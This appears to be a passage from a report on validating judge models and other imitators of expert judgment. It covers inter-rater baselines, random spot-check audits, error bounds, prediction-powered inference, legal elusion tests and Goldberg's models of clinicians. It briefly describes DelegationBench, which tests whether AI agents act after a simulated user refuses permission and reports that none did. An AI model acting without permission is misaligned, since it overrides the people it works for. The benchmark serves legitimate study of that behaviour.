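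Taking only one rating per item is another problem. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Moving from one rating to three improved the choice of judge model more than any other change they tried. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* also recommends more raters per item when researchers want to capture the full range of opinion. It reports that about 1,000 ratings in total can give reproducible results if researchers strike a good balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item.

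### TASTE: judging research proposals

The baseline is hardest to establish where experts barely agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict experienced researchers' preferences between two AI safety research proposals. A model that could do this might take over some reviewing of research ideas, which has no answer key.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, and assigned four to each question. Each researcher scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those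 of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, two researchers agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers reported strong confidence after discussion. Averaging the scores of two discussion partners did not raise agreement, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that discussion added information. Discussion may also have taught researchers which of their judgments deserved strong confidence, in which case part of the rise comes from selecting easier comparisons.

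The team used a language model to sort 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17% a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Discussion can clear up such problems. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. A second reading would not resolve these disagreements, and some of them may have no single right answer.

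For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. This raised agreement on proposals for the same question from 68% to 83%. To get more comparisons, they also paired proposals written for different questions, where the same requirement raised agreement from 64% to 79%. A few proposals appeared in many pairs, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which cut the number of pairs from 166 to 92.

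Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on 77% of these 92 pairs, based on the 85 pairs for which those researchers' scores gave a preference. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared scores from different people, which they think makes the estimate slightly too low. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Other ways of applying the cap gave estimates between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied the labels for 38 of the 92 pairs, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts that person's taste.

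The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the lowest-scoring matched 41%. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. If all 19 had guessed independently on the 92 pairs, we would expect the best to score about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning computation, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. But these results come from the same 92 pairs, so they add less support than results from a fresh set would. Seven models scored below 50%. A model that guessed would do so about half the time, so a score slightly below 50% is not evidence that a model prefers worse proposals.

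Part of the models' difficulty came from judging proposals by how well they answered their research questions. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to ignore this and judge each proposal as research, but the models often considered it anyway. On the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points. A user could fix this fault by changing the prompt, but would never have found it from the overall score alone.

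### The astronomy pilot

The TASTE researchers raised agreement by selecting among their judgments. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) kept the difficult judgments and found that people could hardly agree on them. Mao had computer systems write astronomy research questions using only papers published before a cutoff date. Raters then read abstracts of later papers and decided whether astronomers had answered each question, made partial progress on it, asked the same question without resolving it, or not addressed it.

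Two human raters, a professional annotation team and a non-expert, labeled 90 questions without knowing which system had written them. They chose the same label a little over 40% of the time (kappa 0.17), despite having written decision procedures and worked examples. Five judge models had kappas between 0.17 and 0.26 with the professional team. With human disagreement as the baseline, each model therefore did at least as well as the non-expert. Mao concludes that the set of labels had failed, because neither people nor models could apply it reliably.

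The human baseline is also weaker than it sounds, because one of the two raters was not an expert, and two professional teams might have agreed more closely. A study that reported only that its judge model had matched human agreement would have hidden all of this. If Mao had compared the judge models only with each other, they would have looked even better, because two of the newest agreed with a kappa of 0.60.

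Confidence did not identify the reliable cases here, although it seemed to in TASTE. On the 31 questions where the professional team was most confident, its kappa with the main judge model was only 0.11. Researchers therefore can't assume that filtering by confidence will work in a new field.

The judge model did respond to evidence. When Mao swapped in later papers that belonged to a different question, the share of questions it marked as having received at least some attention fell from 74% to 20%. Mao also found that changing the judge model never reversed the order of the systems in the main comparisons, although some differences vanished. The judge models may therefore be good enough to compare two question-writing systems, even though the share of a system's questions counted as answered depends on the rater. A bias that all the judge models share could still favor one system.

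### The cases the baseline leaves out

Every baseline described here comes from labeled cases, and even a strong result on them may not hold once people use the imitator on something else. Automated essay scoring is a well-known example. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the American testing organization ETS published a framework for approving essay-scoring programs. It called for a weighted kappa, which gives large disagreements more weight, of at least 0.70 between the program's scores and human scores. It also allowed this agreement to be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.

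Comparisons of this kind normally use essays by students who were trying to write well. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. Commercial scoring programs gave some of its essays high marks. The programs had learned features that correlate with good writing in sincere essays, such as long words and varied sentences, but text can have those features without making sense. More human ratings of sincere essays would not have exposed the problem.

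For a model that will be used in several domains, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing it in each one and reporting how many it passes. This works for a handful of domains. With hundreds, finding three annotators for each may be impractical, and the paper leaves open how to choose a representative few. The approach also requires someone to notice that a domain is different, so a kind of input nobody had thought of, such as computer-generated nonsense, would not get its own test.

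Agreement between experts is a weaker baseline on difficult cases. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, even a coin toss will match one of them. Across all the comparisons in TASTE, before discussion, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, and a coin toss would have agreed with a researcher 50% of the time. A standard that low could not distinguish an excellent judge of research from a useless one.

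Filtering avoids the problem of expert disagreement by removing the cases where it occurs, but the result then applies only to the cases that remain. In TASTE, four researchers each compared three proposals for each of 45 questions, making about 540 pairwise judgments. Only 19, or roughly 4%, met the conditions for the benchmark. A research manager who used a model to rank proposals would also need it for the other 96%, including the close calls, where advice would be most useful. Even a model that matched all 92 labels would have shown only that it could recognize large differences in quality that one confident researcher saw.

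Researchers can show this limit by keeping the contested cases and reporting accuracy separately for each level of expert agreement. Baig and colleagues did this on a small scale in their benchmark. Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of the 63 pairs where most comparisons by the other researchers supported it, and on 56% of the 16 pairs where most went against it. Sixteen pairs are too few to establish that the difference is real. With enough such pairs, a steep fall in accuracy as agreement declined would be a reason not to rely on the model for contested cases. Steady accuracy would be harder to interpret, because matching the label on a contested case may mean only that the model agreed with one expert and not the others.

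## Spot-check audits by experts

A spot-check audit tests the model on a sample of target cases that the experts had not labeled before. The experts should label the sample without seeing the model's answers. A few hundred labels can measure how closely the model matches the experts on the cases where people use it. They can also correct an average taken over thousands of the model's judgments.

### Why the sample must be random

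Suppose a hospital has run its imitator on 10,000 children's scans, and radiologists would disagree with it on a share *e* of them. If the radiologists check a random sample in which every scan is equally likely to be included, each sampled scan has a chance *e* of being a disagreement. The share of disagreements in the sample therefore equals *e* on average, whatever kind of model the imitator is and wherever its errors fall. A couple of dozen randomly chosen children's scans would be enough to distinguish the imitator from its twin that gives the opposite answers on children's scans, while no number of adult scans would be enough.

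The disagreement rate in the sample can still be too high or too low by chance. If the true rate is *e*, the standard error with *n* sampled scans is √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). If radiologists disagree with the imitator on 20 of 200 scans, the estimate is 10%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The size of the whole collection hardly affects this margin, so 200 labels would give nearly the same precision for ten million scans.

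An audit of a convenience sample, made up of whatever cases are easiest to get labels for, can misstate the overall error rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 scans are hard, and the imitator is wrong on 40% of those and 2% of the rest, or 5.8% overall. The hospital audits scans that radiologists happened to look at on quiet day shifts, and only 1% of those are hard. The audit's estimate will then be near 2.4%, and auditing more scans from the same shifts will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5.8%.

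Content moderators face the same problem. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the share of problematic comments among those that people have labeled from the share among the rest. If moderators mostly label comments that users have reported, the first share will probably be much higher.

Auditors can give cases different chances of selection, as long as they know those chances and, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes, every kind of case has a real chance of getting a label. They then correct the mix by reweighting, so a case that was five times as likely as others to enter the sample gets a fifth of the weight. This lets them check more of the rare but important cases. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give the example of mental health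 crises, which might make up only 5% of a chatbot's conversations. An audit could draw half its sample from those conversations and use the weights to correct its estimate of the overall error rate.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used a weighted sample to check labels produced by an automated process. The process planted a flaw in a copy of each of 1,858 descriptions of machine learning experiments, so the original should always be the better design. People with graduate training in the field reviewed a sample of the pairs. From their reviews, the researchers estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%, which means roughly 260 pairs may be invalid.

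### When the audit finds no errors

If the imitator's error rate is *p*, a random case is free of error with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* cases in an audit are free of error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that a clean audit leaves open at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If experts find no errors in 300 cases, the bound is 1%, because an imitator with a higher error rate would pass such an audit less than 5% of the time. Each error found raises the bound, to about 4.7/*n* after one error and 6.3/*n* after two, or 1.6% and 2.1% for an audit of 300 cases.

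Some researchers use a more cautious upper limit than the rule of three. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether AI agents ask for permission before acting on a user's behalf. In 268 test runs where the simulated user refused permission, no model went ahead anyway. The paper puts the upper limit on the rate of such failures at 1.41%, higher than the 1.12% given by the rule of three (3/268), because it uses a two-sided interval. Either limit applies only to situations like those in the test, since the runs were not a random sample of real use.

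### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

People often use an imitator to measure an average, such as the share of a new model's answers that are good enough. Suppose an imitator passes or fails each answer. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true share of good answers is *t*, the imitator's pass rate is

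*p* = *Se* × *t* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *t*).

The first term counts good answers that pass and the second counts bad answers that slip through. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 0.6, the true rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this 1978 formula to models used as judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labeled, and provide a confidence interval that accounts for errors in those estimates.

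With these values, the uncorrected pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are good and too low when more than 75% are. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge like this one with 1,000 answers to grade and 200 human labels. Intervals around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate took one of a few values, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

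### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a method that does not need sensitivity or specificity and also works for marks on a scale. Define the error on an audited case as the expert's mark minus the imitator's. The estimate is then

the imitator's mean over all cases + the mean audited error.

Suppose the imitator's marks average 0.80 over 10,000 cases, and experts audit a random 200. On those 200, the experts' marks average 0.05 lower than the imitator's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. The estimate of the experts' average mark over all 10,000 cases is then 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

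The corrected estimate's standard error combines uncertainty about the mean error with uncertainty about the imitator's mean. The first part is 0.4/√200, or 0.028. If the imitator's marks are all 0 or 1, their standard deviation is also 0.4, so the second part is 0.4/√10,000, or 0.004. The combined standard error is √(0.028² + 0.004²), or about 0.029, which gives a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.81. The imitator's average of 0.80 lies just inside this interval, so the audit hasn't quite established that the average is too high. Running the imitator on a million cases would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 audits.

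If the experts' marks are also 0 or 1, about 230 expert labels alone would have given the same precision. The 10,000 imitated judgments therefore added about as much precision as 30 more expert labels would have.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction for sensitivity and specificity when the audit is a random sample of the target cases and both sets are large. The paper also studies a tuned version that weights the imitator's judgments according to how well they track the experts'. The table applies the paper's formulas to the earlier example, in which half the answers are good, with 200 expert labels and a very large number of imitated ones.

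| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2.8 points |

The correction does worse here than ignoring the imitator. It uses the expert labels only to estimate how the imitator errs, not to measure the share of good answers directly. Lee and colleagues found the same with real judge models. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. Lee and colleagues' formula requires a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity to reach at least 85% on both, even in the most favorable case. On an easier set of questions,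 the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

### When the audited cases differ from the target cases

A fresh random sample of the target cases satisfies the assumptions of both methods. Reusing an old audit saves money but may violate them.

Prediction-powered inference requires the mean error to be the same in the audit as among the target cases. Suppose a school audited last year's essays, of which 75% deserved to pass. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the imitator also passed 75%, because it failed as many good essays as it passed bad ones, so the mean audited error was 0. This year only half the essays deserve to pass, and the imitator, with the same sensitivity and specificity, passes 60%. Adding last year's mean error leaves the estimate at 60%, whereas correcting for sensitivity and specificity gives the correct 50%.

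The correction fails if the imitator's accuracy on good or bad essays changes. Suppose this year's bad essays include more polished nonsense, and specificity falls to 0.5. The imitator then passes 70% of the essays, and correcting with the old specificity gives 67%, though the true rate is still 50%. Correcting by last year's mean error would leave the estimate at 70%.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the first kind of shift on about 10,000 pairs of answers. Their method converts a judge model's scores into the labels they predict, and like prediction-powered inference it assumes that the average error is the same in the labeled and target cases. In the target pairs, the first answer was better about 51% of the time. When they changed that share in the labeled pairs, their method's estimate was 0.14 too low at 30% and 0.14 too high at 70%, while the correction's average error stayed below 0.007.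 When the shares matched, however, their method's typical error was 0.009 and the correction's was 0.032. The correction is therefore safer for an old audit whose mix of good and bad cases may be out of date, but less precise when the audit is recent.

### A limit on the labels saved

The saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the imitator's judgments and the experts'. From Chen and colleagues' formula, when imitated judgments are plentiful, tuned prediction-powered inference makes *n* expert labels as good as

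*n* / (1 − *r*²)

labels used alone. In the table's example *r*² is 0.375, so 200 labels do the work of 320. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of about 0.71. In the comparison of graders for student projects, the highest correlation between a model's marks and the teaching assistants' was 0.74, which would cut the labels needed by 55%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge model is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this kind can cut the expert labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades those answers correctly 90% of the time. The judge is most useful if all of its mistakes are correct answers marked wrong. Even then, *r*² is only 0.44, and 100 expert labels with the judge give an estimate as precise as 180 without it. If all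 of its mistakes are wrong answers marked right, the judge marks every answer right and doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

This condition is a serious obstacle when the model under test is one of the best available, because there may be no better judge. It matters less where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because a judge can be more accurate than the model it grades. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the limit allows. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which calculates how many human labels a study needs for a given precision, concludes that expert ratings should remain the standard in areas such as safety and mental health.

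### The transport audit

Much larger savings are possible when one set of labels can serve several models. The risk is that a judge model's scores may not mean the same thing for each of them. Landesberg and Narayan designed what they call a transport audit to check this. They compared five language models, counting the same model with different instructions as a different one. The procedure has four steps:

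1. A cheap judge model scores every answer from every model. A more expensive source labels a small random sample of answers from one of them, the base model.
2. The researchers fit a rule that converts the judge's score, and optionally the answer's length, into an expected label.
3. For each of the other models, they obtain a small number of new labels (they suggest 50 to 200) and test whether the labels differ on average from what the rule predicts.
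4. If they do, the researchers either fit a new rule for that model or decline to report its score.

With labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of model pairs correctly, at one-fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. A label cost about 16 times as much as a judge score. You get the factor of 14 if only the base model's answers need labels. Adding 200 audit labels for each of the other four models would reduce it to about nine or ten.

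Three of the other models passed the audit: a rerun of the base model, a larger model, and the base model with a different prompt. The fourth, whose answers were deliberately unhelpful and confusing, failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels for its answers averaged 0.31 below what the rule predicted. The rule had learned to predict labels from scores on ordinary answers, and these answers got much lower labels at the same scores. The model still came last by a wide margin, so the ranking was unaffected, but its reported score would have been badly wrong.

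GPT-5 again supplied the labels in place of people. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model also from OpenAI. The results therefore show that a cheap model and a small audit can predict an expensive model's labels, but not how well either model matches human experts. The audit also could not reveal a preference that both models share. In a separate experiment on short programming problems, where automated tests supplied the right answers, GPT-4o mini rated its own programs 0.065 too high on average.

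Passing an audit is also weaker evidence than failing one. If the differences between labels and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 50 answers has a standard error of about 0.03 and would usually miss a shift of 0.04. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking low, middle and high scores separately where this matters.

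### The DelegationBench ranking

An audit can change a conclusion as well as a score, as happened in DelegationBench. Ten models judged whether an agent should take proposed actions, such as deleting a file. They later carried out the same tasks themselves with simulated tools. A strict rule checked whether each tool call matched the proposed action in every detail.

By this rule, the models that most often chose to act when asked for a judgment were the least likely to carry out the action correctly. The rank correlation between the two measures across the ten models was −0.758. Someone who relied on this result might have concluded that a model's willingness to act indicated incompetence.

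Pochampally then had two people audit 200 calls, 100 that the rule had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. They did not know which model had made a call, what the rule had decided or how the other reviewer had labeled it. Both found that all 100 accepted calls did what the proposed action would have done. But one reviewer found the same for 88 of the rejected calls, and the other for 92. Most of the rejected calls differed from the proposed action only in format, such as in how the model had written a value.

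The rule had accepted 656 of 1,133 calls, or 58%. Weighting the audited calls to represent all 1,133 raised the estimated share of correct matches to about 95%. Using the audit to correct each model's figure weakened the strong negative rank correlation to −0.236, with a 95% interval from −0.517 to 0.043.

The audit does not support a new ranking. It included only 14 to 18 of the relevant calls from each model, and chance errors in small samples tend to pull a correlation toward zero, so part of the change may be noise. If nearly all calls were correct, the models also differed little in accuracy, which left little to rank. The two reviewers worked in the author's lab. The scorer was a simple matching rule rather than a model of expert judgment, although the same check would work for a judge model.

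Pochampally also used the results to write a more lenient rule, which accepted 88% of the calls. Every audited call it accepted was right according to both reviewers. But Pochampally warns that this result is optimistic, because the new rule was designed with knowledge of the same 200 calls. An audit sample used to repair an imitator can no longer test it independently, so Pochampally set aside another 100 unlabeled calls for that test.

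### The discard pile in legal document review

Lawyers have long used spot-check audits on a large scale. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. Companies may hold millions of documents, so lawyers label some of them and a classifier learns to predict the lawyers' decisions on the rest. The main danger is that the classifier marks relevant documents as irrelevant.

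The usual check is the elusion test. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* describes it as a random sample of all documents that the lawyers do not plan to produce or review by hand. The share of relevant documents in this sample, called the elusion rate, is used to estimate how many relevant documents the other side will never see.

One such test became important in a dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL. The law firm Sidley reports that a sample of almost 2,400 documents contained two relevant ones, an elusion rate of about 0.08%. The special master handling the dispute applied that rate to the discard pile of about 660,000 documents and estimated that it contained about 530 relevant ones. He ruled that problems with the testing justified producing the documents in dispute. The estimate of 530 is imprecise because the sample contained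 only two relevant documents, and a 95% interval runs from about 70 missed documents to about 2,000.

The sample size comes from a rule of thumb. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate an elusion rate to within 2 points at 95% confidence, which led to an "odd fixation" on that number. But in a set of 660,000 documents, 2 points is 13,200 documents. The margin is much narrower when the rate is close to zero, as it was here, but even a tiny rate can add up to many documents.

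A poor search can also have a low elusion rate. The other side wants to know the recall, which is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. If the review had found 10,000 relevant documents and missed 530, recall would be 95%. If it had found only 500, recall would be 49% at the same elusion rate. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents can expose a major failure but give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than people suppose. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that lawyers have already reviewed, both those they marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant.

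Courts have not always required this much. Berman (2026), in *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied*, describes a ruling by a federal court in Washington, D.C., in August 2026. Both sides had agreed to sample the documents marked irrelevant. The plaintiffs also wanted samples of two other groups:

- *Documents marked relevant.* The court refused, because such a sample can only reveal that a party has handed over too much, which the rules allow.
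- *Documents left out before the review began.* The court accepted that this group could contain relevant material. It refused a second check at the end because the parties had already agreed to sample the group at the start.

The reason for the second refusal is that an audit sample can reveal errors only in the collection it came from. A perfect result on the discard pile would have revealed nothing about the documents left out at the start if nobody had sampled them.

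Lawyers now raise the same questions about language models. The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) reports on a case against LinkedIn, which used the tool Relativity aiR to review documents. The plaintiffs asked the court to order LinkedIn to disclose elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool's predictions.

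### Errors that an audit can miss

Random audits require many labels when errors are rare. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no errors, which may be more than the experts have ever labeled. Oversampling helps only if the auditor can guess where the errors are. For example, a hospital that checked only the patients its model had flagged would never find the ones the model had missed. Sensitivity is also hard to measure for rare conditions, because if 1% of patients have a disease, a random audit of 200 will include about two of them.

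The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the experts notice every error in the cases they review. An expert who sees the imitator's answer first may go along with it. If that happens with half of its mistakes, an imitator that is wrong on 10% of cases will appear to be wrong on 5%, and finding no errors in 300 cases will only rule out error rates above about 2%. Having experts label cases without seeing the imitator's answers prevents this, but it isn't always easy to arrange. For example, a lawyer reading a sample from the discard pile knows what the classifier decided about every document in it. Mixing in documents from the other piles, which the broader sampling plan makes possible, would hide the classifier's decisions.

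Even a careful, blind expert can be wrong. Lee and colleagues say they treat human evaluation as the truth, and the other methods here also depend on their reference labels. With enough labels, all these methods arrive at the average the experts would have given, which is fidelity. For example, experts fooled by the tampered video of the diamond would approve the human simulator.

Experts may instead skip cases they admit they cannot judge. Auditors need to count the skipped cases, because skipping turns a random sample into a convenience sample. Suppose experts skip 30 of 300 sampled cases and find no errors in the other 270. If the auditor ignores the 30, the upper bound on the error rate appears to be about 1%. But the imitator could be wrong on every case of the kind the experts skipped, which is about a tenth of all target cases.

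## Early tests of models of experts against later outcomes

Researchers can check whether experts are right by comparing their judgments with later outcomes, but not by having them label more cases. From the 1960s, psychologists compared both experts' judgments and the predictions of models of those experts with what later happened. Their method became known as judgmental bootstrapping, because it uses an expert's own judgments to improve on the expert. (It is unrelated to the statistical technique called bootstrapping.) As Hughes did with the corn judges, the analyst fits a regression to the expert's judgments, then uses its predictions in place of the expert's. The analyst uses the outcomes only to test those predictions.

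Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked when a model of an expert's judgments would be more accurate than the expert. In one of his examples, a psychologist at a suicide prevention center judges from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide, and only occasionally learns what happened. A researcher would have too few outcomes to fit a model to them, but could fit one to the psychologist's judgments. To test whether such a model would be more accurate, Goldberg needed a task with known outcomes, so he had to assume that the result would also hold where outcomes were missing.

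### The lens model equation

Goldberg's comparison starts from the lens model equation, which Hammond, Hursch and Todd published in 1964 and Tucker put into its usual form the same year. It concerns a judge who cannot observe an outcome and has to infer it from cues, such as test scores. The analyst runs two regressions on the same cues. One predicts the expert's judgments and is the model of the expert. The other predicts the outcomes. Four quantities then describe the situation:

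- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the model's predictions of them. In this report's terms, it measures the model's fidelity.
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the regression fitted to them. It measures how well any weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome.
- *G* is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high if the expert weights the cues roughly as the outcomes warrant.
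- *C* is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts of the judgments and outcomes that the regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert has noticed something true that a weighted sum of the cues misses, such as a telling combination of scores.

To derive the equation, put the judgments and the outcomes on scales with a standard deviation of 1. Each judgment is the model's prediction plus a residual. The predictions have a standard deviation of *R*ₛ and the residuals one of √(1 − *R*ₛ²). The outcomes split in the same way, with *R*ₑ in place of *R*ₛ. A regression's residuals have no correlation with the cues, and therefore none with any weighted sum of them. The correlation between judgments and outcomes can thus come only from the two sets of predictions and the two sets of residuals:

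expert's validity = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

The model makes its predictions without the expert's residuals, so the second term disappears. Dividing what remains by the predictions' standard deviation, *R*ₛ, gives

model's validity = *G* *R*ₑ.

Subtracting the expert's validity from the model's gives

model's advantage = *G* *R*ₑ(1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

The first term is the gain from applying the expert's weights consistently. The second is the loss from leaving out any knowledge the expert used that a weighted sum of the cues doesn't capture. Both terms shrink to zero as *R*ₛ approaches 1, since a model that reproduces the expert's judgments perfectly is as accurate as the expert.

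### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg used data that Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality test, and had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis (loss of contact with reality) or neurosis (emotional disturbance without that loss). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 test scores. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores. A weighted sum should miss such patterns, so the task looked like a hard test for a regression.

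For the typical clinician, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The model's validity should then be 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.313. Its gain from consistency is 0.313 × 0.23 = 0.072, and its loss is 0.08 × 0.888 × 0.638 = 0.045, which leaves an advantage of 0.027. Goldberg reported 0.028, a small difference that arises because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people. The typical clinician's ratings correlated about 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's about 0.31.

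The typical model did better than the typical clinician in five of the seven samples. The clinicians would have matched their models if *C* had been about 0.13 instead of 0.08. In one sample of 181 patients, *C* was 0.19 and the typical clinician did better than the model by 0.067.

When Goldberg built the models on all 861 patients, 25 of the 29 (86%) were more accurate than their clinicians. He then built models on part of the data and compared each one with its clinician on the remaining patients:

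| Patients used to build each model | Patients used to test it | Comparisons the model won |
|---|---|---|
| 430 (a half) | 431 | 86% |
| 215 (a quarter) | 646 | 79% |
| 123 (a seventh) | 738 | 79% |
| 86 (a tenth) | 775 | 72% |

A few dozen judgments could be just enough to build a useful model. In the 200-patient sample where clinicians did best, models built on 33 patients outperformed the clinicians in 62% of comparisons, compared with 97% for models built on 66.

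These comparisons tested the model on cases it had not seen. But Goldberg divided the patients by taking every second, third or tenth file, so the new cases came from the same seven institutions as the old ones. The comparisons therefore did not test the model under distribution shift. The 29 clinicians also judged the same patients, so their results are not 29 independent tests. The outcome was a diagnosis by other professionals, who had more information than the test scores.

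Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. This pooled judgment had a validity of 0.35, better than the typical model, while a model of the pool had a validity of 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, raising *R*ₛ from 0.77 to 0.89, so the model had less noise to remove. *C* had also risen to 0.13, which meant that the model lost more of the clinicians' knowledge. Goldberg still saw a use for the model because it was more accurate than a typical clinician and took nobody's time once built.

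Modeling did little to close the gap between good and bad clinicians. The clinicians' validities ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, and the models' ranged from 0.16 to 0.43. Goldberg found no dependable way to identify the best clinician to model without outcome data. How well a regression fitted a clinician's ratings was unrelated to the clinician's accuracy.

### Eleven comparisons

Armstrong collected every published study he could find that compared the accuracy of models of experts with that of other methods. In his table, he judged the models more accurate than the experts in eight comparisons, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one.

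| Task | Experts | Cases used for testing | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of drawn ellipses | 6 | 180 | Small gain |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 29 | 738 | Modest gain |
| Success of PhD students | 1 committee | 19 | Large gain |
| First-year graduate grades | 98 | 110 | Large gain |
| Success of insurance agents | 16 | 160 | Negligible gain |
| Performance of new employees | 3 | 57 | Large gain |
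| Conduct of military conscripts | 116 | 26,197 | Small loss |
| Sales of magazine advertising | 13 | 42 | Large gain |
| Corporate bankruptcies | 43 | 60 | Large gain |
| Stock returns | 5 | 15 | Large gain |
| Loan defaults | 28 | 32 | None |

The eight wins are less impressive as evidence about unlabeled cases. Armstrong describes separate test cases for only three of the eleven: the psychiatric diagnoses, the insurance agents and the stock returns. In at least five of the others, the researchers tested each model on the same cases they had used to build it. This is less serious because they did not use the outcomes to build the models, but the weights may still have suited those cases better than they would suit new ones.

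Some of the large gains also rest on few people. Dawes studied admissions to the PhD program in psychology at the University of Oregon and fitted a regression to the committee's decisions on 384 applicants. Its predictions correlated 0.78 with those decisions, and the committee had admitted nobody whom the model placed in the bottom 55%. Armstrong reports that when 19 of the admitted students had been there for a year, the model's correlation with their success was about twice the committee's. A table that Dawes published in 1979 shows a smaller gain. The correlation with later faculty ratings was 0.19 for the committee and 0.25 for the model. Dawes had committee ratings for only 23 of the students whom the faculty rated, so the standard error of a correlation is about 0.2 and the gain could easily be due to chance. Nobody could observe how the rejected applicants would have done. The model's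 agreement with the committee suggests that it could have spared the committee from reading more than half of the files, but doesn't show that it predicts students' success.

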